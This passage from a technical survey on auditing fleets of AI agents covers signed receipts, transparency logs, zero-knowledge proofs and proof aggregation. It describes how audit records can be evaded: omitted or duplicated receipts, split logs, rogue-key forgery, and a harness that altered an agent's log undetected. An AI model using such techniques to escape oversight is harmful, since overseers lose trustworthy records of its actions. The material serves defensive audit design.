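The equations above also let the aggregator choose the keys, so it could generate its own and sign eight invented receipts. To prevent this, the auditor fixes the root $\kappa$ of a registry, a Merkle tree whose leaves pair each agent's identifier with the public key that verifies its receipts. The aggregator must then supply a Merkle path from each key to $\kappa$. The key may belong to a gateway, protected hardware or an outside service, depending on the evidence the designer chose. Other designs establish an agent's identity through a chain of proofs. If the operator controls the registry, it can add nonexistent agents and pad the count with their receipts, so the auditor should get $\kappa$ from someone other than the operator where possible.

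Each receipt carries its agent's identifier $a$ and a sequence number $s$, both covered by the signature, so that the proof can rule out repeats. The aggregator sorts the receipts by agent and then by number, and the proof checks that each pair $(a, s)$ is larger than the one before. Eight copies of A1 fail at the first comparison. A list of $N$ receipts needs $N-1$ comparisons, each a small range check like the one for the payment limit.

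Sorting works when one aggregator has all the receipts, but if two contractors each prove half of the fleet's day, both could include A1. A nullifier would expose the duplicate. Status Network defines it as the hash of a secret and a scope, so the same secret and scope always give the same value. For receipts, the secret would belong to the signer and the scope would be the receipt's number. Each proof publishes the nullifiers of its receipts, and the auditor rejects any value that appears twice. The registry has to commit to each secret, or the aggregator could invent a second secret for the same receipt. In the cryptocurrency Zcash, nullifiers prevent double spending without revealing which coin was spent. For 100 million receipts, however, the nullifiers would take up 3.2 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, which removes much of the benefit of a short proof.

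When the records are visible, a simple lookup is enough to detect duplicates. *VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025), a system for auditing transactions across blockchains, binds each audit tag to the hash of one transaction and accepts only one tag per transaction.

### Sequence numbers, hash chains and the log

An aggregator barred from repeating receipts can still leave out C2, so the proof also checks that each agent's receipt numbers start at 1 and rise by 1. Without C2, agent C's numbers jump from 1 to 3. The operator can renumber C3 only if it holds the signing key, because the change requires a new signature.

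If each receipt also includes the hash of its agent's previous receipt, the resulting hash chain protects the receipts' content as well as their order. Suppose the key holder signs a second version of C2, for 200 euros. Its receipt number still fits, but its hash doesn't match the one in C3. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, keeps a single such chain, and its checker shows whether a break comes from a missing number, a wrong link or an altered row. Someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole chain, and only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. *Mandato* regularly sends out such hashes as timestamped Merkle roots over batches of records.

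The operator can publish the root of its log in the same way, for example every hour. The auditor then needs to know that each new version of the log only adds to the last. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, solves this with consistency proofs. In an example that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, work through, a log grows from three entries to seven. Let $g$ be the hash joining the first two entries, $c$ and $d$ the hashes of the third and fourth, and $l$ the hash covering the last three. The log's operator sends these four values, and the auditor checks

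$$H(g \,\|\, c) = \rho_{\text{old}}, \qquad H\big(H(g \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)) \,\|\, l\big) = \rho_{\text{new}}.$$

Both roots are computed from the same $g$ and $c$, so the first three entries have not changed. The standard also puts different prefixes before leaves and inner nodes so that nobody can present one as the other. For a log of 100 million entries, a consistency proof has at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

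The combined proof must also cover the whole log. If it shows only that each receipt it covers is in the log, the aggregator can log all eight receipts and prove claims about only the seven harmless ones. Counting prevents this, because a proof that covers $N$ different receipts from a log with exactly $N$ entries must cover them all.

### The audit relation

The complete statement has the public input

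$$x = (\kappa, \rho, T, h_P, N),$$

where $\kappa$ is the root of the key registry, $\rho$ the root of the log for the period $T$, $h_P$ the hash of the policy $P$, and $N$ the number of receipts. The witness contains, for each $i$ from 1 to $N$, the receipt $r_i$, its signature $\sigma_i$, the key $k_i$, the Merkle paths to $\kappa$ and $\rho$, and any underlying data $d_i$ that the policy needs. Let $a_i$ be the agent in $r_i$, $s_i$ its sequence number and $q_i$ the hash of the previous receipt. The relation holds if, for every $i$:

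1. The pair $(a_i, k_i)$ is in the tree with root $\kappa$.
2. $\mathrm{Ver}(k_i, r_i, \sigma_i) = 1$, and the time in $r_i$ lies within $T$.
3. $r_i$ is in the tree with root $\rho$, which has exactly $N$ leaves.
4. $(a_i, s_i)$ comes before $(a_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$ in sorted order.
5. If $r_i$ is its agent's first receipt in the list, then $s_i = 1$. Otherwise $s_i = s_{i-1} + 1$ and $q_i = H(r_{i-1})$.
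6. $P(r_i, d_i) = 1$, and $d_i$ matches the fingerprints in $r_i$.

The fourth condition is needed even though the fifth makes the numbers rise, because the fifth lets numbering restart whenever the agent changes. Without the fourth, an aggregator could list A1, A2, B1, B2 and then the same four again.

For the eight genuine receipts, the first five conditions hold and the sixth fails at C2, so the operator cannot produce a proof. On a day with 100 million calls, one breach would block the proof for all of them. A more practical design makes the number of breaches a public output and lets the auditor decide how to respond.

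An implementation can also save work on the third condition. Since the proof covers every leaf, it can rebuild the tree once instead of following a path for each receipt. For eight receipts this takes seven joining hashes instead of 24, and for 100 million it takes about 100 million instead of 2.7 billion.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses a similar relation for single actions. Its public inputs are commitments, a policy identifier and freshness parameters, and its witness contains the agent's secret and private attributes.

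### Omitted receipts

Suppose the operator drops both C2 and C3 before building the log. Agent C's list now ends at 1, the log has six entries, and $N$ is 6. All six conditions hold even though the payment of 1,200 euros is missing from the log.

One defence is a closing receipt, in which the key holder signs an agent's final number at the end of the period, or zero if the agent was idle. The proof must include a closing receipt for every agent in the registry. Agent C's closing receipt gives the number 3, so a list that stops at C1 fails. This defence does not help if the operator holds the key.

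A participation bitfield takes fewer resources but is a weaker defence. It is a public string with one bit per registered agent, set to 1 if the proof contains a receipt from that agent. As the proof goes through the sorted list, it sets a bit each time a new agent appears. With all eight receipts the bitfield is 1111, and without D1 it is 1110. For 10,000 agents it takes 1,250 bytes. An auditor who knows that D was working that day will notice the zero, but dropping C2 and C3 leaves the bitfield unchanged. The bitfield also reveals which agents were active.

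The payment service may have kept its own copy of C2. If the operator publishes $\rho$, the service can ask for the Merkle path from C2 to $\rho$, which the operator cannot supply. Certificate Transparency gives others a way to check for such omissions by requiring a log to return a signed promise to include each entry it accepts by a deadline. If C2 is still missing from the log after the deadline, the signed promise and the log together show that the log's operator broke the promise.

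But someone has to make that comparison. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no browser that checks for itself that a certificate is in a log, partly because asking about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. For users who opt in, Chrome instead sends the logs' promises of inclusion to a monitor run by Google.

The operator could also keep two logs, one with C2 for the payment service and one without it for the auditor. Each would pass its own consistency checks. If the operator signs its roots, the recipients can prove the deception by comparing them and finding two different signed roots for the same period. They need to compare them over a channel that the operator does not control, because a server that carries its users' messages can alter them to hide the difference (*Fortress*, 2026). *VCT* (2026), a system for recording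 conversations with language models, has a user's devices exchange signed roots over an encrypted channel.

Comparing roots cannot reveal an entry that is missing from every version of the log. This fits Treitz's formal analysis, in which checking promises against the log removed the need to trust the log's operator, but comparing roots did not.

Several Internet-Drafts adapt these methods to agents. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adopts the log structure of Certificate Transparency. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026) gives the log to an independent custodian, who must not show different versions to different parties. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists several competing formats, so an auditor cannot yet rely on a common one.

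*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a second record can expose falsehoods in a log that the log's own hash chain does not detect. The experiment used a modified version of a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 times. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

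Omissions can also be unintentional. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it, and its saved records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Even together, these defences miss some omissions. Agent C might send an email through an account that bypasses the gateway, using a mail service that signs no receipts. The operator might run an agent that is missing from the registry. Or the payment service might collude with the operator and destroy its copy of C2 before anyone else sees it. Zhao proves that this limit is general by comparing two histories. In one, the agent took only the recorded actions. In the other, it also took a forbidden action that nobody outside the operator's control recorded. The records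 are identical, so any check on them gives the same result in both. This applies to SNARKs too, since the same witness yields a valid proof in either history.

### Policies that a proof can check

The policy $P$ has to be a test that a program can compute from the receipts and their underlying data. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes writing such policies as logical formulas and compiling them into polynomial equations. For many common rules the equations are simple:

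- A limit on single payments is the range check given earlier. For a daily limit per agent, the proof keeps a running total and resets it when the sorted list reaches a new agent.
- A list of permitted tools $t_1, \dots, t_m$ becomes $(t - t_1)(t - t_2)\cdots(t - t_m) = 0$, which holds only if the tool $t$ is on the list. A long list can be a Merkle tree instead.
- A cap on tokens is a sum followed by a range check.
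- An access rule can compare two levels. In *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), an agent's clearance minus the classification of the data must be at least zero, with both between 1 and 4.

Checking the data often takes more computation than checking the rule, because the proof must show that the whole payment order hashes to the fingerprint in the receipt. In a hand-built circuit, a range check takes a few dozen equations, while SHA-256 takes tens of thousands for every 64 bytes.

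Gopalakrishna (2026) measured separate proofs for rules of this kind in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. An agent commits to an amount $v$ as $C = vG + rH$, where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is random. For a limit $L$, anyone can compute $L G - C$, which is a commitment to $L - v$. The agent then proves that both $v$ and $L - v$ lie between 0 and $2^{32}$. On one processor core, a 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long.

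Combining 16 range proofs for 64-bit values reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928, but only halved the checking time, from 28.5 to 13.7 milliseconds. The method would not be enough for a fleet of agents because it saves the verifier too little work.

These proofs cover the committed amount, which may differ from the amount paid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes to close it by running the prover in protected hardware and binding the hardware quote and the proof to each other. So far the tests have used only a simulated hardware authority. In the audit relation, the strength of the link between the committed amount and the amount paid depends on who signed the receipt.

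The auditor also has to know which policy the proof applied, so $h_P$ is a public input. If the aggregator could choose $P$, it could choose a rule that every receipt passes. Gopalakrishna's system accepts only policies signed by the organisation's governance team, so that a hijacked agent cannot register a looser limit.

Many important rules have no such test. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, and Zhao's is whether an email discloses identifying information. A program can search for names and account numbers, but a description of someone's job and illness may identify them without either. The operator can have a language model judge each message and then prove that the model ran correctly and approved it, but the proof would not show that the model's decision was right. Other rules depend on facts outside the record, such as whether the person who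 approved a payment understood it.

### A zero-knowledge audit of Model Context Protocol messages

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, December 2025) presents zk-MCP, one of the few working systems close to the audit relation. The system covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents exchange messages as usual and afterwards prove statistics about them to an outside auditor. The paper also describes proofs of token use for billing, but the circuit Jing and Qi measured counts messages by type.

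The witness contains $n$ messages of up to 64 bytes each, in the form `{"type": "X"}`. For each message $i$ and each of eight known types $j$, the circuit computes a value $m_{ij}$ that is 1 if the type matches and 0 if not. It then requires

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} m_{ij} = 1, \qquad \text{count}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{ij},$$

so every message has exactly one type and the totals are correct. The public output consists of the eight totals and one hash per message.

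The circuit checks no signatures, so an agent can invent messages and prove correct totals for them. The other party to the conversation could expose this by comparing the published hashes with its own messages. The proof also does not show that it covers every message in the session.

The privacy claim has a flaw as well. The hashes include no random value, so anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. With eight types in a fixed format, there are few guesses to try. In the paper's formal definition of privacy, an adversary picks two messages and must tell which one a proof is about. The adversary can do this by hashing both and seeing which hash matches. Adding a random value to each hash, as in a commitment, would fix this.

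Jing and Qi tested the circuit with 1 to 512 messages on machines with eight cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Setup and proving time grew faster than the number of messages, while verification time stayed roughly constant. They chose eight messages per proof and reported an overhead below 4.14% of communication costs in sessions with three language models. Elsewhere they describe 4.14% as the share of total time spent on verification. Under either description, the figure is a poor measure of the computation a proof needs, because proving starts only after the session ends.

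The design would need large changes to serve the example fleet. Real MCP tool calls are usually longer than 64 bytes, since each must include the protocol version, method and tool. Even if every call fitted into one message, 100 million calls a day would produce 12.5 million separate proofs, and the auditor would have to check them all.

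## Combining signatures and proofs with pairings

Pairings are functions on the points of certain elliptic curves. For some signatures and proofs, they let an aggregator add up many verification equations, so the auditor only has to check the sum.

### What a pairing does

Points on an elliptic curve can be added together. Adding $a$ copies of a point $P$ gives $aP$. This is quick to compute even when $a$ has 255 bits, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover $a$ from $P$ and $aP$, so $aP$ hides $a$. Anyone can add hidden numbers, since $aP + bP = (a+b)P$, but they cannot multiply them using the curve alone.

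A pairing $e$ allows one multiplication. It takes a point from a group $G_1$ and a point from a group $G_2$, and returns an element of a third group, $G_T$, such that

$$e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^{ab}.$$

It follows that $e(P_1 + P_2, Q) = e(P_1, Q)\,e(P_2, Q)$ and $e(aP, Q) = e(P, aQ)$, so a factor can move from one argument to the other.

A toy version represents each point by its hidden number modulo 11 and defines $e(a, b) = 2^{ab} \bmod 23$. Then $e(3, 7)$ and $e(10, 1)$ are both 12, because $3 \cdot 7$ and $10 \cdot 1$ are equal modulo 11. This version is insecure because it exposes the hidden numbers.

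### Adding BLS signatures

Boneh, Lynn and Shacham proposed the BLS signature in 2001. Signer $i$ keeps a secret number $w_i$ and publishes the key $k_i = w_i g$, where $g$ is a fixed point in $G_2$. To sign a message $m_i$, the signer hashes it to a point $H(m_i)$ in $G_1$ and computes $\sigma_i = w_i H(m_i)$. The verifier checks that

$$e(\sigma_i, g) = e(H(m_i), k_i),$$

which holds because both sides equal $e(H(m_i), g)^{w_i}$. In the toy version, with $g = 1$, a secret of 7 and a message that hashes to 3, the signature is $21 \bmod 11 = 10$, and the check is the equation $e(10, 1) = e(3, 7)$ from above.

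To combine $n$ signatures, the aggregator adds them into one point $\sigma = \sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_n$. The rules for pairings then give

$$e(\sigma, g) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i H(m_i), g) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} e(H(m_i), k_i).$$

The verifier computes one pairing on the left and $n$ on the right, for a total of $n + 1$, compared with $2n$ for separate checks. If everyone signed the same message $m$, the right side simplifies to $e(H(m),\, k_1 + \dots + k_n)$, so two pairings are enough for any number of signers.

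Agents' receipts record different actions, so combining their BLS signatures only roughly halves the number of pairings needed to check them. Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in the draft standard *BLS Signatures*, put the time to check one BLS signature at 2.7 milliseconds, against 0.079 for ECDSA, a widely used scheme without pairings. Even with half the pairings, checking BLS signatures takes about 17 times as long as checking ECDSA signatures one by one.

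The fleet could save more by grouping receipts by key, since the product of the pairings for all messages under one key $k$ is $e(\sum H(m_i),\, k)$. With 10,000 signing keys, the auditor would need 10,001 pairings, which would take roughly 14 seconds. But the auditor would still need all 100 million receipts to hash the messages, and leaving out their 64-byte signatures reduces the day's download only from 47 gigabytes to 40.

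The faster case, in which everyone signs the same message, suits Merkle roots better. Suppose 500 customers each sign the root they received for the operator's log. If the roots are identical, the auditor can confirm this with one combined signature and two pairings, which helps to catch an operator that shows different logs to different people.

### Rogue keys

The shortcut for shared messages is unsafe if signers can register any key they like. Let customer A have the key $k_A$, and suppose the operator wants to make it appear that both of them signed a false root $m$. The operator picks a number $w$ and registers a key $k_M$ that cancels the customer's:

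$$\begin{aligned} k_M &= w g - k_A \\ k_A + k_M &= w g \\ e(w H(m),\, g) &= e(H(m),\, k_A + k_M) \end{aligned}$$

The last line is the verifier's check, with $wH(m)$ as the combined signature. The check passes even though customer A signed nothing. CoCalc's *Break*, a teaching notebook on the attack, credits Micali, Ohta and Reyzin with discovering it in 2001.

The usual remedy is a proof of possession, which requires everyone who registers a key to sign that key with the corresponding secret number, using a hash function reserved for this purpose. The operator cannot do this for $k_M$ because it does not know the secret number, $w - w_A$.

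Boneh and colleagues describe two other defences. The verifier can require all messages to differ, or signers can put their public key in front of each message. Receipts with agent identifiers and sequence numbers already differ, so a verifier who checks that they do is safe. Neither defence works with the two-pairing shortcut, which needs identical messages. For shared roots, the key registry's operator should therefore require a proof of possession before adding a key.

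### Ethereum's votes

The largest deployment of BLS aggregation is Ethereum, a blockchain whose validators vote on which blocks to accept. stakefish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* counts more than 900,000 active validators. According to the wallet maker Zelcore, each validator votes once every 32 slots, and each slot lasts 12 seconds. That makes about 28,000 votes per slot.

Ethereum validators who agree sign the same message, so their combined signature takes less computation to verify than one over different messages. *EIP-8292* (Shukla, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a signature as 96 bytes, the same as a combined signature over a common message. Ethereum swaps the roles of $G_1$ and $G_2$, which makes signatures larger and keys smaller. Without aggregation, the signatures for one slot would take up 2.7 megabytes.

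Even with aggregation, the volume of votes is a burden. *Sticking to 8192 signatures per slot post-SSF*, an essay written when Ethereum had 895,000 validators, describes the "technical sacrifices" this volume requires, such as splitting the votes among several subnetworks. Dapplion reports in *Lighthouse Update #43* that since May 2025 one validator has been able to replace up to 64 older ones, so the number of votes could fall. Ethereum's developers also plan to replace BLS with hash-based signatures, which cannot be combined by addition.

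### Groth16 proofs

Combining leaf proofs saves much more than adding signatures, because each leaf proof already replaces a batch of messages. Groth16, a SNARK that Jens Groth published in 2016, suits this well because its verifier checks only one pairing equation.

Groth16 requires a trusted setup, which picks a secret number $\tau$ and publishes points that hide its powers, such as $\tau P$ and $\tau^2 P$. From these points the prover can compute the hidden value of a polynomial at $\tau$ without knowing $\tau$. The setup thus fixes the verifier's random test point in advance, and the verifier uses a pairing to multiply the hidden values for the test. Anyone who learned the setup's secrets could prove false statements.

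A Groth16 proof consists of three points, $A$ and $C$ in $G_1$ and $B$ in $G_2$. They take up 192 bytes on BLS12-381, a common curve, however large the computation. The verification key contains points $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$ and $S_0, \dots, S_t$. The verifier combines the public inputs $a_1, \dots, a_t$ into a single point $I = S_0 + a_1 S_1 + \dots + a_t S_t$ and checks that

$$e(A, B) = e(\alpha, \beta)\; e(I, \gamma)\; e(C, \delta).$$

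Given $n$ proofs for the same circuit, numbered from 0, the verifier can merge their equations. Raising equation $i$ to the power $r^i$, for a random number $r$, and multiplying them all gives

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} e(A_i, B_i)^{r^i} = e\Big(\sum_i r^i \alpha,\, \beta\Big)\; e\Big(\sum_i r^i I_i,\, \gamma\Big)\; e\Big(\sum_i r^i C_i,\, \delta\Big).$$

Without $r$, an aggregator could combine two false proofs whose errors cancel. With $r$, false proofs pass for at most $n - 1$ of about $2^{255}$ possible values of $r$, because the values that let them pass are the roots of a polynomial of degree at most $n - 1$.

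The right side now takes three pairings, but the left side still takes $n$. The verifier also needs every proof to compute the left side, so this is still only batch verification.

### How SnarkPack halves the problem

In *SnarkPack* (2021), Gailly, Maller and Nitulescu have the aggregator compute the large product on the left and the sum of the $C_i$, and prove that both are correct. They developed the method for Filecoin, a storage network whose members were producing about 500,000 Groth16 proofs a day.

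The aggregator first commits to the lists of all $A_i$, $B_i$ and $C_i$, then derives $r$ by hashing the commitments and the public inputs, so it cannot adapt the proofs to $r$. It multiplies each $B_i$ by $r^i$, which leaves a plain product of pairings to prove.

Protocol Labs' introduction to the method, *SnarkPack* (2021), explains the central step with two pairs of points. The aggregator claims that $c = e(A_1, B_1)\, e(A_2, B_2)$.

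1. The aggregator sends the cross products $L = e(A_1, B_2)$ and $R = e(A_2, B_1)$.
2. A hash of everything sent so far gives a random challenge $x$.
3. The aggregator merges each pair of points into one: $A' = xA_1 + A_2$ and $B' = x^{-1}B_1 + B_2$.
4. The verifier checks that $e(A', B') = L^x \cdot c \cdot R^{1/x}$.

To see why an honest aggregator passes, write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the numbers hidden in $A_i$ and $B_i$:

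$$(x a_1 + a_2)(x^{-1} b_1 + b_2) = (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2) + x\, a_1 b_2 + x^{-1} a_2 b_1.$$

The toy version uses $a = (3, 5)$, $b = (2, 4)$ and $x = 3$, whose inverse modulo 11 is 4. The merged values are $3 \cdot 3 + 5 \equiv 3$ and $4 \cdot 2 + 4 \equiv 1 \pmod{11}$, and their product is 3. On the other side, the exponents of $c$, $L$ and $R$ are 4, 1 and 10, and $4 + 3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 10 = 47 \equiv 3 \pmod{11}$.

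If the aggregator claims a false $c$, whose exponent is wrong by $d$, it can try to compensate with errors $d_L$ and $d_R$ in the cross products. It must choose these errors before it knows $x$, and the check passes only if $d_L x + d + d_R x^{-1} = 0$. Multiplying by $x$ gives a quadratic equation, so at most two values of $x$ satisfy it.

For longer lists, the aggregator cuts each list in half and merges the halves element by element in the same way. One round turns 8,192 pairs into 4,096, and after 13 rounds one pair is left for the verifier to check. The aggregator sends a fixed number of elements per round, so the proof grows with the logarithm of $n$. The same rounds handle the sum of the $C_i$.

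The verifier must check that the merged points come from the lists the aggregator committed to. It can do this because the commitments are also products of pairings. For a list of $A_i$, the commitment is $\prod e(A_i, V_i)$, where the key points $V_0, V_1, V_2, \dots$ encode the powers $1, \tau, \tau^2, \dots$ of a secret $\tau$ from a trusted setup. In each round, the aggregator merges the key along with the list, and the verifier updates the commitment.

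Merging a key of $n$ points would take the verifier $n$ steps, but the result has a simple form. With four points, and multipliers $y$ and $y'$ in the two rounds, the final key hides

$$1 + y'\tau + y\tau^2 + yy'\tau^3 = (1 + y\tau^2)(1 + y'\tau).$$

For any length, this is a polynomial in $\tau$ with one factor per round. The aggregator supplies the final key and proves at a random point that the key matches the polynomial. The verifier can evaluate the polynomial in $\log_2 n$ steps.

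A single setup would be unsafe because Groth16 publishes the powers of $\tau$ in both groups. With $P$ in $G_1$ and the key $(Q, \tau Q)$, the lists $(\tau P, 0)$ and $(0, P)$ have the same commitment, $e(P, Q)^\tau$. SnarkPack therefore commits to each list twice, with keys from two independent setups that Zcash and Filecoin had already run. Two different lists would then have to collide under both secrets, which SnarkPack shows is infeasible under new assumptions about pairings.

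### What SnarkPack achieved

In 2021, SnarkPack combined 8,192 proofs in 8.7 seconds on a 32-core machine. The combined proof was 40 kilobytes, compared with about 1.6 megabytes for the separate proofs. Verifying it took 163 milliseconds, compared with 621 for verifying the separate proofs as a batch. Protocol Labs later switched to a faster software library and reduced the 163 milliseconds to 33.

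The method doesn't help when there are few proofs to combine. Gailly and colleagues found that a combined proof was smaller than the separate proofs only when it covered more than about 150 of them. With the faster library, which also speeds up batch verification, Protocol Labs found that SnarkPack was quicker to verify from 256 proofs upwards.

The aggregator needs only the proofs and their public inputs. An operator that makes its own leaf proofs can therefore hire a contractor to combine them without showing it any receipts, provided the public inputs reveal nothing sensitive.

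### Hekaton: one computation on many machines

SnarkPack treats its proofs as unrelated, but batches of receipts are linked. If one batch ends with agent C's second receipt and the next begins with its third, the second batch must use the correct sequence number and hash from the first. *HEKATON* (Rosenberg, Mopuri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for computations in general. It cuts a large circuit into parts, has a separate worker prove each part with a variant of Groth16, and aggregates the proofs.

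To pass values between parts, Hekaton uses a shared memory. The aggregate proof covers two lists of memory accesses, one sorted by part and the other by address. In the list sorted by address, neighbouring entries with the same address must have the same value, so all parts see the same memory. To show that the two lists have the same entries $t_i$ and $u_i$ in different orders, the workers check at a random $r$ that

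$$\prod_i (r - t_i) = \prod_i (r - u_i).$$

Each part multiplies its own factors into the running products and passes the results to the next part. This adds 13 gates per shared value, where a gate is one addition or multiplication in the circuit, while a Merkle path would take thousands of gates per value.

Parts with different circuits have different verification keys. An aggregator that could choose the keys could make false proofs pass, so Hekaton commits to all the keys during setup. It also puts every part's inputs and outputs into a Merkle tree, so all parts share the same few public inputs.

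Hekaton proved a circuit of $2^{35}$ gates, about 34 billion, in under an hour on a computing cluster. In the largest aggregation test, a 32-kilobyte proof covered 262,144 parts and took 83 milliseconds to verify. Hekaton also benefits much more from extra machines than an ordinary prover does. When Rosenberg and colleagues gave the ordinary prover 32 times as many cores, its output per core fell from 38,000 gates a second to 1,200, while Hekaton's fell only from 34,000 to 33,000.

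The Hekaton paper estimates that its system is about three times as fast as Pianist, an earlier distributed system. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not run Pianist on large circuits and instead extrapolated from its published results, which also used a faster but less secure curve.

One of Hekaton's test applications resembles an audit's key registry. A server keeps a directory of users' public keys and must raise a version number whenever it changes a key. Hekaton proves that every update in a batch followed this rule. A user who has been offline can then compare two version numbers instead of checking every update in between.

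### Mira: merging the equations themselves

Beal and Fisch, in *Mira* (2024), use folding, which merges two statements into one of the same size. Two Groth16 equations do not simply add up to a third, because multiplying out $e(A_1 + xA_2,\, B_1 + xB_2)$ produces mixed terms. Mira makes room for these by adding a number $u$ and an error term $E$ to the equation:

$$e(A, B) = e(\alpha, \beta)^{u^2}\; e(I, \gamma)^{u}\; e(C, \delta)^{u}\; E.$$

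An ordinary proof has $u = 1$ and error term $E = 1$. To merge two proofs, the aggregator commits to a correction $T$, which contains the mixed terms, and then receives a random $x$. The merged proof has $A = A_1 + xA_2$, and likewise for $B$, $C$, $I$ and $u$, while its error term is $E = E_1 T^x E_2^{x^2}$. A small circuit proves that the aggregator merged correctly. The circuit contains no pairings, which take many equations to express. Only the last merged equation needs a pairing check.

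This alone would show only that some set of proofs was valid. Mira also adds each proof's public inputs and verification key to a Merkle tree, so the verifier can tell which statements the final proof covers.

Mira combined 16 proofs in 80.3 seconds with 6.9 gigabytes of memory. Nebra UPA, an existing aggregation system, took 5.8 times as long and used 9.7 times as much memory. Beal and Fisch did not compare Mira with SnarkPack, which combined 1,024 proofs in 1.4 seconds on a different machine. At those speeds, SnarkPack is thousands of times faster per proof. Mira is attractive when the final proof must have a constant size or the leaf proofs come from different circuits. SnarkFold (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had already achieved constant verification time, but only for proofs that share a circuit.

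### Limits for an audit

SnarkPack can only aggregate proofs of one circuit, so an audit with leaf proofs over both receipts and hardware quotes would need two aggregates. Hekaton can mix circuits fixed at setup, and Mira can mix any Groth16 proofs on the same curve.

Groth16 also requires a setup for each circuit. A new audit policy usually changes the circuit, but the operator can avoid this for simple changes by making values such as the payment limit public inputs. The setup is usually a ceremony in which many participants each contribute a secret and then destroy it. Gailly and colleagues describe ceremonies with hundreds of participants that lasted for months. The result is safe as long as one participant was honest, so an auditor who distrusts the operator has good reason to take part.

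The setup also limits the size of the circuit. Filecoin's setup allows $2^{27}$ gates, about 134 million, and Filecoin has to split each of its storage proofs into ten. Hashing one 467-byte receipt with SHA-256 takes hundreds of thousands of gates, so a leaf proof could cover a few hundred receipts at most, far fewer than the 100,000 assumed earlier. The fleet would need hundreds of thousands of leaf proofs a day. Hash functions designed for circuits take only about 300 gates per call, but the services that sign the receipts would have to adopt them.

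Public inputs can take up more space than the proof. SnarkPack's verifier must read all of them, and in the 2021 test each proof had 350. At 32 bytes each, the inputs for 8,192 proofs total 92 megabytes, while the aggregate proof is 40 kilobytes. If each leaf proof instead has a single hash of its inputs as its public input, the total falls to 262 kilobytes, but the leaf proofs take more computation to generate because the circuit has to compute that hash.

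Finally, pairing-based schemes are not secure against large quantum computers, which could recover $a$ from $aP$. An attacker with one could compute any signer's secret from the public key, or the setup's secrets from the published points, and then forge signatures and proofs that pass every check in this section. An audit file that must stay convincing for decades should not depend on pairings alone.

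## Recursive proofs: a proof that checks other proofs

SnarkPack, Hekaton and Mira merge verification equations, so they only work for proofs whose equations have a suitable form. Recursion avoids this restriction because the aggregator runs each proof's ordinary verifier and then proves that they all accepted. The aggregator can therefore combine proofs about receipts, hardware quotes and model runs, if someone has written each verifier as a circuit or a program.

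### The core step

A SNARK's verifier mostly hashes data and does arithmetic, and equations can express both. To merge two proofs, the aggregator proves a relation with public input $(v, z)$ and witness $(z_1, \pi_1, z_2, \pi_2)$:

$$V\big(v, (v, z_1), \pi_1\big) = 1, \qquad V\big(v, (v, z_2), \pi_2\big) = 1, \qquad z = M(z_1, z_2).$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the statements of the two proofs, $M$ is the rule for joining them, and $v$ is the verification key. In practice $v$ is often a hash of several keys, one for merges and one for each kind of leaf proof. The auditor receives only $v$, $z$ and the new proof.

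The key has to be a public input because a merge must also accept proofs from earlier merges. The circuit cannot contain its own key as a constant, since the setup algorithm computes the key from the finished circuit. Each merge therefore passes the same $v$ upwards, and the auditor compares the value at the top with the published one. Without that comparison, an aggregator could use the key of a circuit that accepts everything.

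Recursion also needs knowledge soundness, for the same reason receipts do. A proof that $V$ would accept usually exists even when $z_1$ is false, but an aggregator with limited computing power could not have found it.

### Chains and graphs of parties

Valiant introduced incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) in 2008 for long computations that proceed in steps. Each step turns a state $z_{t-1}$ and some new data $w_t$ into the next state, $z_t = F(z_{t-1}, w_t)$. The proof at step $t$ shows that

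- the prover knows $z_{t-1}$ and $w_t$ with $z_t = F(z_{t-1}, w_t)$, and
- the prover knows a valid proof for $z_{t-1}$, unless $z_{t-1}$ is the agreed starting state.

The key requirement is that the proof's size and the time to update it both grow more slowly than the number of steps (Datta, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Incrementally Verifiable Computation for NP from Standard Assumptions*).

For agent C in the earlier example, the state could hold the number of receipts, the hash of the latest one and the total paid. After C2, the state is $(2, H(C2), 1840)$. To add C3, the prover checks one signature, one hash link and one earlier proof, no matter how long the agent has been running.

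Proof-carrying data (PCD), which Chiesa and Tromer proposed in 2010, extends this from a chain to a graph of parties who need not trust each other. Chiesa (2010), in *Proof-Carrying Data*, starts from the idea that security often means maintaining some property at every step of a computation. In PCD, a test called the compliance predicate, $\phi$, defines that property. A party receives messages $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with their proofs, adds local data $w$, and sends a message $z$ with a proof that

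$$\phi(z, w, z_1, \dots, z_m) = 1$$

and that every incoming message had a valid proof. The local data stay with the party that used them if the proof system is zero-knowledge. An aggregation tree is a graph of this kind in which each merge has two incoming messages.

### A tree over eight leaf proofs

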